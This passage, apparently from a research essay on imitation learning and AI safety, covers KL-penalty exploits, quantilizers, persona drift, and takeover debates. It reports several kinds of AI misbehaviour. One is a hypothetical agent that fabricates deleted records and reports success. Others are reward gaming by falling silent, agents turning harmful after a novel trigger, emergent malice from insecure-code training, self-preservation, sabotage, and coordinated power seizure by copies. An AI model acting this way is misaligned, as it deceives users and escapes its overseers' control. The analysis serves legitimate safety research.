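But Tsui had inserted these mistakes, and many were easy to recognise. When he showed models mistakes that they had made themselves and left uncorrected, they caught only 4.3% to 10.8%, even when the mistakes appeared to come from the user. The models may not have known enough to recognise the rest, and a habit of writing "wait" will not help much with mistakes that a model cannot detect.

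Researchers have also used reinforcement learning to teach recovery. Sinha and colleagues trace the idea to Ranzato and colleagues, who proposed in 2015 that a model learn to correct its own mistakes. Kumar and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to self-correction in 2024.

By 2025, some reasoning models no longer made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones. Sinha and colleagues tested Qwen3 models trained with reinforcement learning to write out their reasoning before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. But their written reasoning did not refer back to those answers, so they may have avoided the effect by ignoring the mistakes. Removing most of the history also helped models that did not reason first. Asking models to check their earlier work was less successful. It helped some at first, but the checking used up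 the space available for text, and the Qwen3 reasoning models often failed at it, sometimes making new arithmetic errors.

An agent can ignore an old mistake if the next step does not depend on it. But an agent that has deleted the wrong file has to notice the mistake and restore the file. Newer systems complete much longer tasks, which suggests that they can now recover from many such errors, since a task lasting hours offers many chances to go wrong. Completion rates alone do not show how often they recover, or which part of their training produced this ability.

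How a model learned to recover also affects the safety argument. If people write the examples of correction, the model is still imitating people. If a reasoning model writes them, that model is the demonstrator, so the claim that no human would cause a catastrophe no longer applies directly. If the model learns from rewards, it may learn ways to recover that no person would use.

### A safe lane with no way back

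A safety rule can also put an imitator into a state for which it has no demonstrations. Geiger and Straehle (2022), in *Fail-Safe Adversarial Generative Imitation Learning*, give an example in which a human driver follows another car at a steady speed and a safe distance, and never leaves this state. The imitator usually copies the driver, but at each step it has a small probability $\delta$ of accelerating by mistake. Its momentum then carries it too close to the car in front. It has learned to recover from there, and it returns to its normal position after spending three steps away.

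Engineers now add a rule that blocks unsafe actions, without retraining the imitator. When the imitator accelerates by mistake, the rule permits only one action, moving to the side strip. The car is safe there, but neither the human driver nor the imitator ever went there during training. The imitator therefore never learned to rejoin the road, and it stays on the strip for the rest of the run.

After $t$ steps, the probability that the car has left its normal position is $1-(1-\delta)^t$, the same formula as for a delivery robot that gets lost for good. With $\delta = 0.001$ and 1,000 steps, the car spends an average of about 368 steps away from its normal position. Without the rule, it would spend about three steps away, but it would come dangerously close to the other car about once per run. The rule prevents these close approaches but, measured by steps away from the normal position,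 makes the imitation more than a hundred times worse.

Geiger and Straehle recommend having the rule in place during training, so that the imitator practises with it in a simulator and can learn either to avoid the side strip or to leave it. They prove that the gap between the imitator's performance and the driver's then grows at most in proportion to the length of the run, provided that training brings the imitator's overall behaviour close to the driver's. If engineers add the rule only afterwards, the gap can grow with the square of the length, until the imitator performs as badly as a run allows.

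On recordings of real motorway driving, training with the safety rule made little difference. Imitators without the rule crashed or left the road in 11% to 22% of runs. Imitators that drove with the rule never did, even if they had trained without it. Training with the rule brought the imitator's path at most about 3% closer to the human driver's. But Geiger and Straehle measured this over only four seconds, which leaves little time for a car to get stuck. The side strip case is therefore better evidence that a safety rule can trap an imitator than that it often does.

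### Recovering safe conduct

The car on the side strip has failed at its task but has not harmed anyone. An agent can also complete its task after a mistake and still do harm. For example, it might delete a customer's records by mistake, rebuild them from guesses, and report that everything went well. A conscientious person would have stopped, told the customer, and tried to restore the real records.

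None of the experiments in this section tested whether a system will admit harm or undo it. Hu and colleagues counted completed sub-tasks, Laskey and colleagues counted clear paths to a bottle, and Tsui counted correct final answers. Their results show only that examples of recovery can help a system finish its work.

The selection effect could be even stronger for safe conduct. Careful demonstrators rarely do serious harm, so the recordings contain few examples of them admitting to it. Engineers can nudge a robot's arm and record how a person responds, but they cannot make a volunteer injure someone or betray a confidence to record what the volunteer does next. They could ask volunteers to act out such situations, but this would have the same drawback as any staged failure.

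Text imitators have more to learn from, because people write apologies, confessions and accident reports. But people also write denials and lies, and a model that copies many people has to guess which kind of person is writing. Suppose that 1% of writers lie in half of their statements, and the rest lie in one statement in a thousand. An accurate predictor gives the first statement about a 0.6% chance of being a lie. If it is a lie, the writer is probably a habitual liar, so the predictor raises the chance for the next statement to about 42%.

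When the model generates its own text, it will seldom lie at first, but after one lie it will often lie again, even though it is predicting human writing perfectly, because the first lie is evidence that the writer is dishonest. If it were imitating one person known to be honest, an earlier lie would not count as such evidence. This example is only a calculation, and the rise in mistakes that Sinha and colleagues observed was in adding numbers, so whether misconduct spreads in the same way remains to be tested.

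Researchers could test this by adapting Tsui's method. They would give a model a record in which it had already done something harmful, such as sending private data to the wrong person, and let it continue the work. In a matched version, another agent would have caused the same harm. The researchers would count how often the model reported the harm and tried to limit it, and score this separately from whether it finished the task. If the model reported the other agent's harm but not its own, it would be able to identify the safe response but fail to apply it to its own actions.

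## How an imitator could come to exceed human ability

Beyond-human states, which no person could bring about, matter for a pure imitator only if it can become more capable than the people it copies. Researchers disagree about whether it can.

To demonstrate a task, a person has to know roughly how to do it well. A chess player, for example, has to know which moves now will lead to a win much later. Leike and colleagues argue that following demonstrations therefore "typically does not lead to strongly superhuman performance". But judging a result is often easier than producing it. Someone who would never have found Move 37 can still see that AlphaGo won the game, so a reward for winning can teach moves that no demonstrator knows.

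Training also doesn't reward an imitator for doing better than its demonstrator, because the logarithmic loss is lowest when the imitator's probabilities match the demonstrator's. If a player finds the winning move in a certain position 40% of the time, an imitator that always plays it gives zero probability to the player's other moves, so its expected loss is infinite.

But these arguments apply to an imitator that makes each decision as one person would, at that person's speed. Developers can get more capability from the same imitator without further training.

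### Speed and numbers

A copy of a person that works 100 times as fast would do ten years of that person's work in about five weeks. If a security engineer finds one serious software flaw a year, a thousand copies of that engineer working at this speed would find about 270 a day, as long as they did not keep finding the same ones.

None of the copies understands anything that the engineer does not. *Conditioning Predictive Models* defines superhuman ability by the individual task, so running many imitators for a long time does not count as a higher level of intelligence. The copies could still gain working access to far more systems than any person could break into, which would put them in a state no engineer has ever been in. Cohen and Hutter's historical evidence is that nobody has ever taken control of humanity, but the people in that history worked at human speed and could not copy themselves.

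However, if the engineer always overlooks a certain kind of flaw, all thousand copies will overlook it too, whereas a large group of different people would not all miss it.

### Averaging out mistakes

An imitator of many different people can do better than any of them by avoiding their individual mistakes. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained networks to predict the moves in online chess games between players below a chosen rating, with no reward for winning. A network trained on players rated no higher than 1,000 and another with a limit of 1,300 both played at a level of about 1,500. Under the usual rating formula, a player rated 500 points above an opponent should score about 95% against them.

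The improvement depends on the *temperature*, a setting that controls how strongly a program favours its most probable choices. At a temperature of 1, the program picks each move with the probability it predicted. Near 0, it almost always picks the most probable move. Zhang and colleagues found that their networks needed a low temperature to surpass the players they had learned from.

For example, suppose that in some position each player finds the best move 40% of the time and otherwise makes one of six mistakes, each 10% of the time. An imitator at temperature 1 also finds the best move 40% of the time. At a temperature near 0 it finds the best move almost every time, as a vote among many such players would, because the players choose that move more often than any single mistake.

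Zhang and colleagues prove that an ideal imitator at temperature 1 cannot beat the best of its demonstrators, since its expected score is the average of theirs. The proof assumes that each demonstrator is equally likely to have answered in any situation. But people tend to write about subjects they know, so an imitator can pool their knowledge even at temperature 1. Suppose a heart specialist and a skin specialist are each right 95% of the time in their own field and 55% in the other's. If each writes only about their own field, the imitator is right 95% of the time in both, while each doctor averages 75% across the two.

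In chess, most of the gain came from a small number of positions. Lowering the temperature raised the network's estimated chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move, but by more than 5 points in some positions. At the lower temperature, the network chose a strong chess engine's top-ranked move 29.6% of the time, compared with 22.6% at temperature 1. It still played at a modest level, but it no longer made some of its worst mistakes.

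A third network, trained on players rated up to 1,500, did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues think its data was not varied enough, and they found that stronger players chose more similar moves in common positions. But the two successful networks also reached only about 1,500, so networks of this size may be unable to play much better from a written list of moves. Training a larger network on the same games would help distinguish between these explanations.

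A majority vote removes only mistakes that people do not share. If 60% of players fall into the same trap, an imitator at a temperature near 0 falls into it every time. This could also affect safety. If 30% of people would ask permission before deleting a customer's files and 70% would go ahead, the low-temperature imitator would never ask. It would also drop very rare harmful actions, which could make it safer than the people it copies. In both cases it behaves differently from them, so a bound based on its closeness to them does not apply. In the chess example, the total variation distance between the imitator and a player is 0.6 for a single move.

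Zhang and colleagues say their results are not evidence that a model can find solutions human experts could not. Averaging helps an imitator choose the best of the answers people commonly give, but it does not supply an answer nobody has thought of.

### Predicting people in unusual circumstances

*Conditioning Predictive Models* proposes another way to get slightly superhuman work from a system that only predicts. It treats a language model as a model of the world that predicts what text will reach its training data. A prompt then serves as evidence, and the model predicts what would follow if the prompt had really appeared. Developers could show the model a good researcher's notes from the start of a project and ask for the notes the same researcher would write a year later. If the prediction were accurate, they would have the results of a year's research without waiting a year.

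To write the notes a researcher would have after a year's work, the model would still have to work out what the researcher would discover, which may take about as much thought as discovering it. A weaker model would write notes that only looked like the real ones.

Even a very good predictor might infer a different source for its prompt than the developers intended, because they can give it only observations, such as a page with a newspaper's name at the top. The paper's example is a report that Evan Hubinger, its first author, has moved away from the San Francisco Bay Area. A model with little information about him might infer that he had gone home to his family, while one with the information that he grew up in the Bay Area might infer that there had been an earthquake, and would then predict a very different future.

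The more serious danger is that the model might predict the work of an AI instead of a human. Suppose the model assigns a 1% probability to any given document being written by an AI. Suppose also that one in ten AI documents reaches a certain standard, compared with one in 10,000 human documents. If developers ask for a document of that standard, an accurate model assigns a probability of about 91% to an AI having written it. The model then imitates that AI, and the developers can no longer use the safety of human behaviour to judge whether the result is safe. The higher the standard they ask for, the more likely an AI author becomes.

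The paper suggests choosing prompts that lead the model to predict humans. Developers might, for instance, date the document to a time before capable AI systems existed. But if no person of that time could plausibly have written it, the model may treat the date as false. The method is therefore better suited to eliciting work slightly beyond what people usually produce than work far beyond it.

### An imitator that goes on learning

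People can also go beyond what they know by studying a subject for months or years. Steven Byrnes and Cole Wyeth, who both work on AI safety, disagree about whether a pure imitator could do the same. Their exchange began with Wyeth's plan for a person to take advice from a slightly more intelligent assistant under strict rules. Developers then train an imitator on what the pair does, and the imitator replaces the person in the next round.

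Byrnes objects that imitation can capture what a person knows at one time but not how that person learns over months. Replacing the person with an imitator would therefore lose the ability the plan most needs. Developers could add a separate method of learning, but the argument that imitation is safe would not cover what the system learned that way. His example is a program trained to copy Pac-Man players who were kind to the ghosts. If it then keeps learning from the game's score, it will soon stop being kind to them.

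Wyeth replies that he wants to improve the imitation without adding a separate goal, so that it stays faithful over longer periods and includes the way people learn. The system could change its own *weights*, the numbers adjusted during training, as long as it had learned to change them as a human learner would.

Byrnes's *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* explains why he doubts this is practical. He imagines a program that learns the Atari game Breakout by reinforcement learning, changing its weights over a million steps. Developers train a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the program's moves throughout this process, then fix the transformer's weights. To continue the program's improvement, the transformer would have to reproduce the effects of millions of weight changes without changing its own weights. An imitator with unlimited computing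 power could search through every possible program until it found the learning program itself, but a real transformer can only approximate that program as closely as its fixed weights allow.

Byrnes accepts that a network can imitate a few steps of learning from the text in front of it. He doubts that it can imitate learning over long periods, in which each new idea depends on earlier ones. He proposes removing all traces of linear algebra from a model's training data and then giving the model textbooks on the subject. He predicts that the model could not answer hard questions that went beyond the books. A person could answer them after weeks of study, which would change the person's brain.

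One commenter replied that a model can write notes to itself, so that each step builds on earlier conclusions. Byrnes answered that notes are only more text. Someone who has never studied matrices would gain little from notes on the subject written by their future self, and a model with fixed weights would be in that position every time it read its own notes. The commenter thought that reinforcement learning might teach a model to write explanations suited to itself. If so, the model could learn more, but part of its training would no longer be imitation, which is the problem Byrnes raised at the start.

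Byrnes acknowledges that nobody has run the linear algebra experiment. In the exchange with Wyeth, he also suggested a test that would be easier to score. Researchers would train AlphaZero, a program that learns chess by playing against itself, to a rating of 2,500. They would then train another network on the record of AlphaZero's progress, freeze its weights, and see whether it could keep improving to 3,500. Wyeth agreed that a present-day network would fail, but he expects a better imitator to succeed if it can play about as many games as AlphaZero would have needed.

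Wyeth's reply shows that, in principle, there are options beyond the two Byrnes offers. But the safety argument would be harder to make for an imitator of a learner. Someone who studies computer security for twenty years may end up with different values as well as more skill, and a faithful imitator would change in the same way. Developers would need to know that the person stayed safe throughout, and would need recordings long enough to show how people change. If Byrnes is right, pure imitators will stay close to what people already know. They would then be less likely to reach beyond-human states, and developers would have a strong reason to add reinforcement learning.

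### Choosing the best of what a human might do

Developers can also give an imitator a goal while limiting how far the goal pulls it away from human behaviour. One way is to build a *quantilizer*, which Taylor studied in 2016. It works as follows:

1. Start with all the actions that a human might take, each with its probability.
2. Rank the actions by how well they score on the goal.
3. Keep the highest-scoring actions that together make up a fraction $q$ of the total probability.
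4. Choose among those at random, in proportion to the human's probabilities.

With $q = 0.001$, the quantilizer acts as the human does in the best 0.1% of attempts. If the quality of the human's attempts follows a bell curve, the quantilizer's average result is about 3.4 standard deviations above the human's average. It would be far better than the human at the task while taking only actions the human might have taken.

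Its risk also has a simple limit. Write $h(a)$ for the human's probability of action $a$ and $\pi_q(a)$ for the quantilizer's. The quantilizer divides the probabilities of the actions it keeps by $q$, so that they add up to 1, and gives the others no probability. Therefore $\pi_q(a)$ is never more than $h(a)/q$. If $c(a)$ is the harm from action $a$, and is never negative, then

$$\sum_a \pi_q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \sum_a \frac{h(a)}{q}\,c(a) \;=\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a h(a)\,c(a)$$

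A quantilizer's expected harm is at most $1/q$ times the human's. If the human would cause a catastrophe once in a billion attempts, a quantilizer with $q = 0.001$ causes one at most once in a million. The developers do not need to know which actions are harmful, and the limit holds even if the score is badly wrong.

But the guarantee weakens quickly if the agent chooses this way at every step. Each choice can multiply the probability of a harmful series of actions by $1/q$, so $T$ independent choices can multiply it by $1/q^T$. With $q = 0.001$, three choices raise the upper limit on a one-in-a-billion probability to 1, which rules out nothing. Even an agent that always picks from the better half of human actions loses the guarantee after 30 steps, because $2^{30}$ is just over a billion.

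The developers could avoid this by ranking whole runs instead of single actions. For example, an imitator might write 1,000 complete drafts of a program, and the developers could keep the one with the best score. The chance that they pick a harmful draft is at most 1,000 times the chance that a given draft is harmful. This works only if nobody uses a draft before the developers choose one, so it does not work for an agent whose actions take effect immediately. Such an agent cannot carry out 1,000 versions of a negotiation and keep the best.

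The calculation also assumes that the actions come from the human. If they come from an imitator, the factor $1/q$ multiplies the imitator's risk. In the earlier example, a billion recordings guaranteed only that an imitator would do something forbidden in at most 0.2% of runs. Multiplying that limit by 1,000 gives 200%, which guarantees nothing.

### Reinforcement learning held close to an imitator

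Developers of language models usually take a looser approach. They train the model to earn reward and penalise it for moving away from the original text predictor. The penalty is the KL divergence from the predictor, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the model's probability for an output to the predictor's, averaged over the model's outputs. It is measured in *nats* when the logarithm is natural. In 2024, Cohen and colleagues wrote that all the most advanced language models used this method.

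A limit on KL divergence gives a much weaker guarantee than a quantilizer does. If an event has probability $p$ under the original policy and $x$ under the agent, a limit of $b$ nats guarantees only that

$$x\log\frac{x}{p} + (1-x)\log\frac{1-x}{1-p} \le b$$

A quantilizer with $q = 0.001$ has a KL divergence of about 6.9 nats, and it causes a one-in-a-billion event at most once in a million runs. Another agent with the same divergence could cause the event in more than a third of its runs. A quantilizer limits how much the probability of each action can increase, whereas KL divergence limits only an average, so an agent can use all of its allowed divergence on one improbable event.

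Cohen and colleagues still prefer KL divergence to total variation distance, because KL divergence becomes infinite if the agent might do something that the original policy never does. If the original policy were a person who would never delete a company's backups, a limit on KL divergence would in principle rule out deleting them. But an imitator of that person usually gives deletion some small probability, so an agent could behave exactly like the imitator, with zero divergence from it, and still have infinite divergence from the person.

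Their main theorem shows how an agent can exploit this uncertainty in a new situation. It applies to a Bayesian imitator that considers every computable explanation of the human's behaviour and gives simpler ones more weight. The argument runs roughly like this:

1. Take any explanation of the human's past behaviour, and change it so that after some event that has never happened, the human pursues the agent's goal almost perfectly.
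2. If describing this change takes $\Delta$ bits, the changed explanation starts with at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the weight of the original.
3. Recordings made before the event cannot change this ratio, because both explanations fit them equally well.
4. After the event, the agent can follow the changed explanation at a total cost of at most $\Delta$ bits, or about $0.69\Delta$ nats.

The penalty does not depend on how long the agent continues to act harmfully. In the earlier example of an event missing from the recordings, the imitator assigned odds of 1,000 to 1 against the human turning harmful. An agent that turns harmful there incurs a penalty of about 6.9 nats for its first harmful action. The imitator then treats that action as proof that the human has turned harmful, so it predicts the later harmful actions and they add no penalty, even though the human might have refused every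 one of them.

The theorem matters most when both the event and the goal are easy to describe. "Maximise total reward", for example, is a very short goal, and an agent could wait for a simple event that had never happened before. Cohen and colleagues assume that the agent is clever enough to find a dangerous plan and that such plans earn the most reward. Their ideal imitator would need unlimited computing power, so the theorem does not directly describe any existing model.

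Their experiment with Mixtral tested part of this argument. The agents that learned to play a silent teacher had a total allowance of 10 or 20 nats for a transcript of 256 tokens. The larger allowance averages less than 0.08 nats per token, but it was enough for an agent to fall silent and also switch from double to single line spacing, which let it fit in more replies and earn more reward.

When Cohen and colleagues made the conversations longer without raising the total allowance, the agents did not become more like ordinary teachers. Empty replies were about as common as before with an allowance of 10 nats and more common with 20. Developers who look only at the average divergence per token could therefore miss a large change in behaviour. The experiment does not confirm that the highest-reward plans are generally simple, because silence, though simple, also happened to suit this particular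 reward.

Cohen and colleagues connect their result with a 2023 experiment by Gao and colleagues, who trained models on a simplified reward and measured how well they performed on the intended one. As the models moved further from the original predictor, their performance on the intended reward first rose and then fell. This supports the view that a moderate KL divergence can permit bad behaviour, but it does not show that an imitator's uncertainty caused the decline.

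An imitator can also be too certain. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) describes an experiment that kept the imitator's average action the same but reduced the spread of its actions around that average. As the spread approached zero, the KL penalty became extremely large and training became unstable. With a small spread, learning slowed or failed entirely, even when the average action was accurate. Making an imitator more confident is therefore a poor remedy, because it also penalises harmless improvements very heavily.

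Cohen and colleagues instead propose a cautious imitator that considers several plausible explanations of the human and gives each action the lowest probability it has under any of them. If the true explanation is among them, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the human would. An agent held close to the imitator is then at least as close to the human, and an action that the human would never take stays impossible. The probabilities may add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the agent has to ask a human for help. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version. Cohen and colleagues expect that even a practical version would allow only "decently superhuman" performance, because any rule that keeps an agent close to human behaviour may also keep it from the best plans.

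## What a human would do in a position no human has held

The bound on an imitator's risk compares the imitator's runs with a human's runs from the same starting position. If an agent becomes more capable than people, it may reach positions where no human has ever acted. The comparison then depends on what a human would have done there.

Christiano's definition has the user operate the machine by remote control. In his essay on Arbital, he foresaw that machines would gain abilities their users lack, and he suspected that developers could deal with this by giving the user AI help. For example, one AI might handle basic movements while the user decides how to combine them. Such help makes up for the user's lack of skill, but it doesn't show what a person would do with a machine's speed, copies or knowledge.

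### Three unusual positions at the controls

Suppose the machine acts a thousand times faster than a person. Nobody can send commands at that rate, so the user could operate it only if everything stopped between commands, as it could in a simulator. One day of the machine's work would then take the user 1,000 days, or nearly three years. Christiano's definition doesn't specify whether "what the user would do" means what the user would do after three years at the controls or what a rested user would do on first seeing the situation.

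An agent working at this speed also loses more working time when it stops to check with someone. If a colleague takes ten minutes to answer a question, the agent loses the equivalent of a week. A person who always asks before deleting a customer's files might stop asking if every answer took a week.

An agent that was one of a thousand copies would know that the other 999 were probably making the same choice. Developers could put a thousand people at the controls, but they would not be copies and would often disagree. A clerk who approves a doubtful expense claim because one claim makes little difference would, as one of a thousand copies, have to consider the effect of a thousand approvals. Nobody knows whether the clerk would then refuse, because nobody has been in that position. Fiction offers little help either. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) lists the ability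 to coordinate with many copies of oneself among the traits that seldom appear in fiction.

The hardest position to define is that of an agent with knowledge no person has, such as one that works directly with genomic data or industrial sensor readings. A user who saw the same raw numbers and couldn't understand them would probably ask for help or do nothing, and an imitator that did the same would be safe but useless. If the user has to understand the numbers first, someone must teach the user, and the teaching may change how the user acts. For example, a person who learned hacking at a security company might use access to a thousand hospitals' computers differently from one who learned it among criminals.

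### Three objections

Critics can object in three ways to the premise that "what the human would do" has a definite and safe answer in such positions:

- **No fact settles the answer.** The question has several meanings, and nothing about the human picks one of them.
- **The recordings do not reveal the answer.** There is a fact about what the human would do, but the imitator has to guess it.
- **The human would behave badly.** The imitator could predict the human perfectly and still do harm.

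### Deciding what the question means

Developers can make the question definite by describing a procedure that someone could carry out. For example, the user might read a summary of the situation, think for an hour and consult two colleagues before giving a command. There would then be a fact about which command the user would give, even if nobody ran the procedure.

But different procedures can give different answers. A rested user might immediately shut down a machine that had gained access to hospital files, while a user who had spent three years at the controls might have got used to such access. An imitator can match only one of them. The bound on risk also depends on which one it matches, because the bound starts from that human's probability of causing a catastrophe.

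One option is to base the definition on a person in better circumstances than any real person has. Wei Dai proposed something like this because of problems with human values that he describes in *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety*, a forum post from December 2018. His example of an idealised human is a computer emulation of a person's brain, living with other people in a familiar and supportive virtual world where nobody can manipulate it. An AI would ultimately serve the values such people would reach after reflection, and would learn from real people in the meantime.

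Other researchers questioned whether idealised people would judge better. One said he would often trust real people in a difficult situation more than idealised people reasoning about it from far away. Another replied that idealised people could choose to have any experience they thought would improve their judgement. Vladimir Slepnev pointed out that idealisation could also change how people act, because an idealised person might conclude that they were probably living in a simulation.

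Developers can't find out which procedure is right by recording more real people. They would have to choose one, and their choice would partly determine how the agent behaves in the positions where the stakes are highest.

### How a learner fills the gap

Once the developers have chosen a procedure, the imitator still has to predict its result without having seen anything similar. Many policies fit the recordings equally well and differ only in new positions. Which one the imitator learns depends on its own tendencies, which come from the network's design, how training adjusts it, and whatever else is in its data. Krueger's worry that an imitator might learn to plan without human limits is about one such tendency.

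Researchers can observe some of these tendencies in language models. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic propose that a model first learns to simulate the many characters in its training text, real and fictional, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the helpful "Assistant". On this view, when the Assistant is in an unfamiliar position, the model infers what such a character would do from the other characters it has learned.

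In a position no human has held, a model sometimes draws on what ordinary people do. A Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer that it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. A human shopkeeper could do this, and the model apparently gave its own character the same ability. Other times the model draws on fiction. When researchers supplied the beginning of a private thought about a secret goal, Claude Opus 4 continued it by giving the goal as making paperclips, a stock example in stories about AI takeover. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that any part of Claude's later training encouraged this goal.

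A fine-tuning experiment by Betley and colleagues in 2025 gives stronger evidence. They trained a language model to write insecure code in response to simple programming requests. The model then expressed wishes to harm people or take over the world, although the training examples mentioned neither. According to Marks and colleagues, this happened because a person who secretly puts security flaws into code is more likely to be malicious, so training made the Assistant more like a malicious person. Other researchers tested this by changing the requests so that the user openly asked for insecure code. The model did not become broadly malicious, even though it learned from essentially the same code. So the model's behavior in new situations depended on what the code suggested about the character writing it.

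Training can also give a model tendencies that affect text outside the Assistant's replies. Marks and colleagues wrote a user's message in which a coin flip decided whether the task was a probability puzzle (heads) or a program for poisoning a city's water (tails). They stopped the message just before the result and had the model continue it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of the message, it strongly favoured whichever result led to the task that Claude prefers. The base model usually gave each result a probability of about 50%, so the preference came from later training.

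Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an AI assistant's behaviour comes from simulated characters. On one view, the network only runs a simulation, and any goals belong to the characters in it. On the opposite view, the network has its own goals and plays the Assistant as an actor plays a part, so it could drop the part in an extreme situation. They guess that training may become less likely to produce human-like characters if it covers extremely novel settings, such as running hundreds of scattered factories directly. No person could demonstrate what to do in such settings.

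### Which character appears in a long conversation

Long or strange conversations offer a milder test, because people have them but developers may not have prepared the Assistant for them. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured how far Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B moved away from the Assistant during such conversations. Outside researchers can study the internal workings of all three models.

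To build their measure, the researchers instructed each model to play 275 roles, including an editor, a jester and a ghost. In each role, the model answered 240 questions under five instructions, which gave 1,200 responses per role. The researchers recorded the network's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally while producing text, and averaged them for each role. They then subtracted the average over the roles the model had fully adopted from the average for its normal behaviour. They call the resulting direction in the space of activations the Assistant Axis. A low reading along this direction means the model is acting less like the Assistant.

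In the main experiment, another AI system played the user in 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects. The models stayed close to the Assistant while helping with code or writing, but moved much further away in conversations that resembled therapy and in philosophical discussions about the nature of AI. This happened with all three models and with each of the three AI systems that played the user, even though nobody was trying to make the models misbehave.

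This drift only partly resembles compounding error. The content of the user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's next reading, but only about 10% of the variation in how much the reading changed from one reply to the next. Lu and colleagues conclude that the latest message matters more than the model's previous position. In one conversation, Qwen was playing an insider trader but returned to the Assistant's usual range after several ordinary requests for explanations. It then refused the next harmful request in half of the repeated runs. But users also respond to what the model has said, so the user and the model can still lead each other further from that range.

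Lu and colleagues also tested whether moving away from the Assistant makes harm more likely. They gave a model a role, asked it an unrelated question, and then made one of 440 harmful requests. Models further from the Assistant complied more often, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52, so distance accounted for about 15% to 27% of the variation in compliance. The role itself also mattered, because "demon" complied more often than "angel" even though the two were about equally far from the Assistant.

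The researchers then tried to keep the models from moving too far. Their method, *activation capping*, raises the reading whenever it falls below a chosen minimum $\tau$:

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\; 0)$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations at one layer of the network, $v$ is the Assistant Axis, scaled to length 1, and $\langle h, v\rangle$ is the reading. If the reading is 3 and the minimum is 5, the formula adds 2 units of $v$ to raise the reading to 5. If the reading is above 5, nothing changes. The best settings applied this to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

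Capping reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% on prompts designed to make a model adopt a harmful role, without lowering its scores on tests of general ability. Without capping, such prompts succeeded in 65.3% to 88.5% of attempts across the three models, so roughly a quarter to a third of attempts would still succeed after a reduction of this size. Capping also changed the outcome of several worrying conversations. In one, Llama had endorsed a simulated user's wish to leave the world behind, but with capping it recognised signs of serious distress.

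These results are limited because the users were simulated, and none of the models was among the most capable available or had training in step-by-step reasoning. The models were also not pure imitators, although the same axis affected base models too. When Lu and colleagues pushed base models towards the Assistant end, the models more often described themselves as helpful professionals such as therapists and consultants. The Assistant therefore seems to draw partly on human characters in the training text. But even if developers kept a model close to that character, they would not know what the character would do if it ran at a machine's speed or as a thousand copies.

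### People with great power

A better predictor would not help if the person being imitated would do harm. Wei Dai calls such cases *human safety problems*. Machine-learning systems often fail on inputs unlike their training data, and Dai sees no reason to expect human values to be different. A person's sense of right and wrong developed in a narrow range of circumstances and may be unreliable outside it.

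Dai gives the example of a computer game in which seemingly conscious creatures have evolved by accident. He asks whether the player may turn the game off, whether saving it first makes a difference, and whether it matters if identical creatures exist in another copy. Always leaving the game running is not a safe answer, because it could waste resources that might do more good elsewhere. Few people have firm intuitions about these questions, but an imitator would have to answer on their behalf.

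Other researchers doubted that the comparison with machine learning was so close, because people can reason explicitly about unfamiliar situations, and this has worked well far outside the conditions in which humans evolved. One commenter trusted instinct more than reasoning, because a theory of society can lead people to endorse mass killing that they would instinctively recoil from. Dai replied that instinct is unreliable in new circumstances and that people can also find wrong arguments very persuasive. He later suggested using instinct and reasoning to check each other, although both can be wrong in the same way.

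*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, argues that an AI that had only copied human goals and ways of thinking could still surpass people, because it could run many instances of itself that exchange information quickly. If it had also copied people's instinct for self-preservation or their moral flaws, such as sometimes deceiving others to advance their own interests, this advantage could make it seriously dangerous. The paper also cites arguments that agents with almost any goal will tend to seek power.

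How much of this applies depends on what the imitator copies. A user operating a machine remotely is in no danger when someone switches it off. But a language model learns from people who fear death, and it may respond to shutdown as they would to a threat to their lives. Christiano's definition would therefore protect against some self-preserving behaviour that imitating human text would allow.

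Even a decent person might have reasons to resist. Marks and colleagues warn that if the Assistant seems to have done menial work without agreeing to it, a model might portray the character as resentful, and an AI might then sabotage its developer. A volunteer who found themselves one of a thousand unpaid copies would have more reason to complain than most employees. Cohen, who co-wrote the paper with Hutter and the one with Bengio, argues that operators could prevent such resistance with suitable incentives. He thinks that if the tasks were within human ability and the imitators were fairly content, an imitator would have to be very unlike a human to organise a rebellion against everyone's interests.

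Readers of Cohen and Hutter's paper debated what people would do with almost unlimited power. One critic argued that the only reason people haven't taken over is that they couldn't, so history is almost no evidence of whether they would be willing to. He agreed that imitation is probably safe, but only because he doubted it would give an AI such power.

A defender of the paper answered that most people care less about extra money as they become richer, so someone who received $10 million would probably invest it rather than take great risks to gain $10 trillion. The defender added that people usually gain power gradually, and that a good imitator would do the same. The critic thought this too was a result of limited ability. He said he would be surprised if fewer than 10% of people would take $10 trillion without broad consent if they could do so unpunished.

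Both sides expected very few people to want human extinction, so this exchange weakens Cohen and Hutter's narrow conclusion less than it weakens a general claim that imitators are safe. The critic's estimate is about seizing great wealth, which could do enormous harm without killing everyone. His reason for optimism also weakens as an imitator becomes faster and more copies of it run. The defender's reason does not depend on the imitator staying weak, but it assumes that people's attitudes to wealth and risk would stay the same after a huge increase in power, which no one has tested.

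### Whether imitators would check one another

The defender also argued that there would be many imitators, and that none would become all-powerful overnight. New inventions have usually spread through an economy, so a single imitator would be unlikely to overpower all the other imitators and all humans. If one tried to seize control, the others could stop it.

How well this works depends on how different the imitators are. Suppose a takeover succeeds only if at least 500 of 1,000 imitators join it, and each has a 1% chance of joining. If they decide independently, the probability of a takeover is less than $10^{-700}$. If they are identical copies of one person in the same position and all reach the same decision, the probability is 1%, however many copies there are.

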